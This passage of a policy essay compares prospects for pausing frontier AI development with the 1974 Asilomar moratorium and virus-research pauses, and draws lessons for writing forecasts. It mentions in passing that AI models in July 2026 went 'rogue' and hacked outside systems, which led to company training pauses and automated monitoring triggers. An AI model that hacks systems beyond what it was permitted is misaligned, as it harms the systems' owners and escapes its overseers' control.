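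The small number of frontier developers should make agreement easier. If four companies each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a halt, the chance that all four would accept it would be 41%. With twenty companies, the chance that all would accept it would be 1%. But such an agreement may be illegal. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal pact to slow development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

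According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Law360). The date of a joint halt could therefore depend on a judge or on Congress, an obstacle that the histories of the 1974 moratorium do not mention.

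The money at stake is also far greater. Basu reports that Anthropic, in a leaked share prospectus, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies can afford a short delay, and may gain from looking careful, but a long delay could send customers to a rival. They have less financial reason to resist safety rules that let work continue. According to Grace, biotechnology companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, partly because the companies had more money to spend on safety.

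Biologists mostly competed for scientific credit, while AI companies compete for customers and their governments compete for power. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A seven-month American pause might not erase this lead, because followers advance partly by learning from the leader and have less to learn as they catch up (Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026).

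Suppose a follower seven months behind gets half its speed from its own research and half from the leader's work, and the second half shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader stops, the follower needs 14 × ln 2, or about 9.7 months, to catch up. Those proportions are invented, but they illustrate why a leader may be able to pause for longer than the length of its lead before being caught. Rivalry still makes a joint halt less likely, and its timing harder to predict, because each side's willingness to stop depends on how fast the other is moving.

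A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result, but an AI company can profit from a model without revealing how it was trained. Rivals would therefore want inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the monitoring of computing power into three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring dangerous amounts outside a control system, finding any that already exist outside it, and keeping computing power inside the system from leaving it. Research is probably harder to monitor than computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for doing so, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations.

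Verification also becomes harder with time. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a secret project could reach the level at which AI was paused sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable for only 18.9 months. That is longer than the seven-month moratorium of 1974 but shorter than the 38-month funding pause. The figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but the reasoning behind a limit seems sound as long as computing power keeps growing.

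### What has changed since 2015

The comparison has changed most on the last point in the table, how immediate the risk looks. In 2015, Grace compared Asilomar with work on AI safety to learn whether people had ever succeeded at something that seemed so unpromising. Grace considered six features, including how novel the danger was, how hard it was to assess, and whether people could learn from mistakes. The two cases looked alike on several of them.

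The biological and AI cases differed most in timing. The biologists were worried about experiments that someone could do within months, and David Baltimore told Grace that participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Most AI safety work in 2015 was about risks at least 15 years off. The other large difference was who raised the alarm. Eminent molecular biologists led the effort in 1974, but "AI researchers are rarely the people leading action on AI risk", Grace wrote.

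Both differences are much smaller now. OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, and the break-ins that month involved models that already existed. Anyone still relying on the 2015 comparison would underestimate the chance of restraint.

Since Grace's study, AI has become more like the biology of 1974 in the six features Grace chose, but much less like it in commercial stakes, which may matter more. These stakes were not among the six and came up only later in the study, as one of many factors that people thought had mattered at Asilomar.

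### Berg's doubts and the critics of Asilomar

Berg doubted that others could repeat Asilomar. In remarks from 2001 that Peterson reproduces, he blamed financial interests and ethical conflict, but he also described advantages his group had. The technology had taken the public by surprise, the scientists had broken the news themselves, and they had acted quickly, visibly holding back their own research.

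AI developers have only some of these advantages. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents. But Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is also too late to settle the matter before opposing camps form, because people have argued about it publicly for years.

Berg was blunter in a 2008 essay, where he advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he wrote, "it will simply be too late" (quoted in Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong*, 2024). Frontier AI is almost exactly such a field. In the same essay, he repeated his view that a conference on such a contentious subject would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation" (quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the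 Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*). Read as a forecast about AI, his remarks have been right so far about joint rules. They would have been little help in predicting that individual companies would delay their own training, which he did not discuss.

Other critics think Asilomar was a bad model from the start. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that its real legacy is self-governance by scientists rather than any particular rule. According to Blue and Hogan's summary, he objects that the people who stand to profit from a technology should not be the only ones to shape it.

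Blue and Hogan apply this criticism to AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference centre, where AI researchers and entrepreneurs produced 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan complain that many participants had a financial interest in AI and that prominent critics of the industry were absent. They also say that talk of distant catastrophes drew attention away from existing harms, such as surveillance and discrimination. (The last complaint is weaker after the incidents of July 2026, which were neither distant nor speculative.)

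An undemocratic meeting can still produce a halt that people observe, so this criticism does not settle what forecasters should expect. But it does suggest that people who profit from a technology will agree more easily on principles than on a halt. The order of events in AI supports this. The institute published principles first and called for a pause only six years later, whereas Berg's group asked for a halt before holding the conference. Blue and Hogan wrote in 2024 that the chance of a moratorium was "slim to none" because companies wanted profits, and no leading developer had observed the pause.

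The critics' remedy might slow agreement. Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that Asilomar had succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. A meeting that also considered jobs, inequality and corporate power would represent more people's interests, but its participants would have much more to disagree about. If governments took this approach to AI, a forecaster should allow years for agreement.

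### Where the comparison holds

An outsider trying to predict restraint in AI does have some advantages over an outsider in 1974. Only a few companies matter, and their leaders have published long explanations of what worries them. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Berg had given up his own experiment by 1974, but he had published nothing comparable about when he would ask others to stop.

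A few people can also act quickly. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Including the delays in September and November, there were four known cases in about five months. Three followed an incident, much as Berg's 1971 decision followed a colleague's alarmed phone call.

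Leaders' statements are still an imperfect guide to what they will do. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways that are not obvious. Biologists' motives could be mixed too. Robert Pollack, who made the phone call to Berg, told Grace that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

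One company's restraint may encourage others. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice once a few people have told them. If this also works for delays, one company's pause could bring others closer to their thresholds. The events of 2026 don't show that it does, because both companies had recent incidents of their own and may have paused for that reason alone.

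### Four lessons for writing forecasts

**Ask about each kind of restraint separately.** For AI developers, at least four questions are worth asking, each with a deadline:

- Will the head of a frontier developer publicly call for a slowdown?
- Will one developer delay a major training run by at least 30 days for safety reasons?
- Will three or more developers agree to halt the same kind of training?
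- Will a government forbid a kind of training by law or binding order?

Germline editing shows how a forecast becomes ambiguous when it doesn't separate a call for a moratorium from an actual one. Suppose that in December 2018 someone had given a 60% chance that "scientists will impose a moratorium" by the end of 2020. The Brier score would be 0.16 if the judge counted the March 2019 call, and 0.36 if only an actual moratorium counted. Separate forecasts of 60% for a call and 3% for a global moratorium would have scored 0.16 and 0.0009, and the judge would not have had to decide what counted.

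The minimum length of a pause matters too. Nolan reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools automatically trigger a pause if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. If a question counted pauses of any length, a routine alarm might be enough for a yes.

**Ask what would follow a trigger.** The chance of a delay is

P(delay) = P(trigger) × P(delay if trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(delay if no trigger)

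In an invented example, a serious incident has a 40% chance of happening within six months, and a company would delay training 60% of the time after an incident and 15% of the time without one. The overall chance of a delay is then 0.24 + 0.09, or 33%. A forecaster who has written down these estimates can change the forecast from 33% to 60% as soon as an incident happens. Forecasters can also make estimates that depend on whether a policy is adopted. Lifland estimates that if every developer had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two months.

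The 2014 funding pause only partly supports this lesson. In October 2013, an observer might have put the chance of a pause at 3% overall and 10% if there was a major laboratory scandal. The conditional forecast would have scored 0.81, which is better than the overall forecast's 0.94 but still poor. The condition would also have needed careful wording. An observer would naturally have specified an accident with an enhanced virus, but none of the actual accidents involved one, so a question worded that way would have been void even though the pause happened.

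Forecasts of when a halt will start need wide ranges. If a forecaster knew that a halt had exactly a 2% chance of starting each week, the median wait would be 34 weeks, but the 80% range would run from about 5 weeks to 114, with a 10% chance of an earlier start and a 10% chance of a later one. In practice, nobody knows the weekly chance that precisely.

Even that range can be too narrow. A forecaster who used the same 2% in January 2012, when Ron Fouchier feared a government halt, would have waited 143 weeks for the funding pause.

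The length of a halt is also hard to predict once it has started. If Anthropic's six-week delay overran by the same proportion as the two halts in virus research, it would last between 18 and 36 weeks. A company has stronger reasons than a funder to resume on schedule, so the range of plausible lengths should include six weeks as well as eight months.

**Forecasts should be recorded before the event.** A useful record includes the probability, the deadline, the rule for deciding the answer, and whether the forecaster has inside information. Nobody seems to have written down how strongly Baltimore and others doubted that the 1974 moratorium would work, so their doubts can't be scored. About forty years later, Baltimore told Grace that he knew of nobody who had predicted the discovery of efficient methods for joining DNA. He may well be right, but Hans Kornberg's letter of June 1974 is better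 evidence of what people expected because it has a date on it.

Insiders at AI companies could make the most informative forecasts, but they may now be reluctant to write them down. Because the antitrust complaint relies on what executives have said in public, an employee might reasonably worry that a written 70% chance of a joint halt would look like evidence of a secret agreement. A neutral organisation could collect forecasts and publish them after the deadline. Keeping them sealed until then would also stop them from influencing the outcome. A court might still be able to order their release, so lawyers would need to design the arrangement before anyone relied on it.
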